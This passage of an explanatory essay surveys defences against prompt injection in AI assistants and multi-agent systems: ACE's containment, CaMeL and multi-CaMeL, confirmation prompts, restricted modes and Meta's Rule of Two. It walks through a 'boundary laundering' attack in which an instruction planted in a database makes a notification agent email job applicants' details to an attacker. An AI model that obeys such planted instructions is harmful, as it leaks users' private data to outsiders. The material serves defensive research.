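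Another component then looks for installed apps that could fill these roles. It considers each pairing separately, so Quick Ride's description can't get Metro Hail excluded. An app could still exaggerate its own abilities to get chosen. If several combinations would work, the system prefers one that needs fewer privileges, such as access to files or the network. Before running anything, it also checks that no data can reach an app that isn't cleared to receive it. In one example, it rejects a plan that would pass bank details to an email app cleared only for personal data.

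In ACE, each app runs in its own container, a sealed environment with only the permissions it needs. The assistant treats an app's answer as a number or a string of text and never puts it into a model's prompt. This is why the attacks on IsolateGPT's hub fail against ACE.

*ACE* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 1,054 *InjecAgent* cases. An attack counted as a success only if it got the attacker's app to run, so the test doesn't cover apps that return false information. With the best pair of models, the assistant completed 75.2 percent of the users' requests. Most failures came from matching apps, because the planner had to guess what kinds of app might exist. The evaluation gives no figure for an unprotected assistant on the same requests, so it doesn't show how many of the failures the design caused.

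ACE's users must also label the sensitivity of their data and of each request, which few people would do for every question they ask an assistant. If users forget, the system won't detect a leak. The version in the paper handles one request at a time and doesn't yet support conversations.

### Protected agents that talk to each other

In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues published an attack on a group of agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants' information. The coordinating agent could call a database agent, which read the records, and a notification agent, which could send Slack messages and emails. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

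The database agent fetched the records without letting its planner read them, as CaMeL requires. The coordinating agent had its quarantined model summarise them, and its planner didn't read the summary either. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction as trusted text and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

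Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Every agent followed CaMeL's rules, yet the label disappeared when the text moved from one agent to the next. The researchers ran the agents without any data policies, but policies inside each agent might not have stopped the leak, because the applicants' details reached the notification agent as ordinary words in a request, with nothing to show that they were private.

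Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions written by a planner, and the other carries outside data with its labels attached. The receiving planner reads the instructions but sees the data only as a named variable. In a version of *AgentDojo* adapted for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0 percent with the two channels. Protecting each agent separately therefore stopped nearly all the attacks in that test, but someone who knew about the boundary could target it, as the researchers did. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest of the five models they tried.

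The conditions for this attack already exist in app stores. PromptArmor found that about two in five Claude connectors seem to call an outside AI service. If Claude sends such a service a request that includes a stranger's text, the service cannot distinguish the user's words from the stranger's. To prevent this, companies would have to pass each other labels showing who wrote what, and trust the labels they receive.

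### From prototypes to products

All the trials of these designs used benchmarks or small demonstrations. Wu and colleagues released IsolateGPT's code and worked with LlamaIndex, which makes tools for building assistants, to offer it as an add-on, but this does not show that it is widely used. In May 2026, ChatGPT still had no such isolation. Wang and colleagues argue that a real fix would need separate contexts, tracking of sources, or permissions attached to data, each of which would require a large investment. They suggest that, in the meantime, ChatGPT at least tag each message an app posts with the app's name. The tag would show the model and the user which app posted the message, but unless software acts on the tag, any protection would depend on the model taking it into account.

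Products mostly rely on simpler measures, most commonly a prompt asking the user to confirm an action. Research on containment designs offers almost no evidence on whether people read these prompts. Wu and colleagues assumed the users' answers instead of observing them. *ACE* criticises IsolateGPT for tiring its users, and Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", but neither measured this effect.

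In IsolateGPT, one exchange between two apps can require the user to approve the function, the request and the answer separately. Somebody who makes ten such requests a day could see 30 prompts, nearly all of them legitimate. The warnings might still stand out if they rarely appeared on legitimate requests, but Wu and colleagues don't report how often they do. An automatic check, such as Claude Code's Auto Mode, avoids most prompts but again depends on a model's uncertain judgement.

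The designs that track labels could make prompts rarer and more informative, because the software would ask only when an action broke the rule and could give the reason. In the auditor's case, the prompt might show that the address came from an email by John and that the auditor doesn't yet have access to the report. The user can judge that in a few seconds. Nobody has yet tested whether people would read such a prompt more carefully than a plain request for permission to send an email.

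Restricted modes remove abilities instead of asking the user to approve their use. They are easy to understand, but they work only if the restriction covers every tool with the same effect. Atlassian's switch for Rovo's web search did not. A rule about who may read the data is less likely to fail this way because it applies whichever tool carries the data, but developers still have to identify every tool that can send data out.

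Blocking links is a narrow version of the reader rule. OpenAI, for example, checks links against a public index without considering what the assistant has read. A label check would instead refuse to send private data to any outside site, even a well-known one that forwards requests, as Bing did in the SearchLeak attack. It would let the assistant open unfamiliar pages if no private data had influenced the request.

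Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is simpler to apply than labels. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision. The rule is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property also covers actions that can do harm without leaking anything, such as deleting files.

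A developer can check the Rule of Two by listing an agent's tools, without labelling any data, but this also makes the rule coarse. An assistant that can read and send email already has all three properties, so the rule requires human supervision for the most ordinary use of an assistant, which means relying on confirmation prompts again. Like the trifecta test, the rule misses attacks such as Quick Ride's surcharge, because an assistant can compare fares without accessing private data or changing anything.
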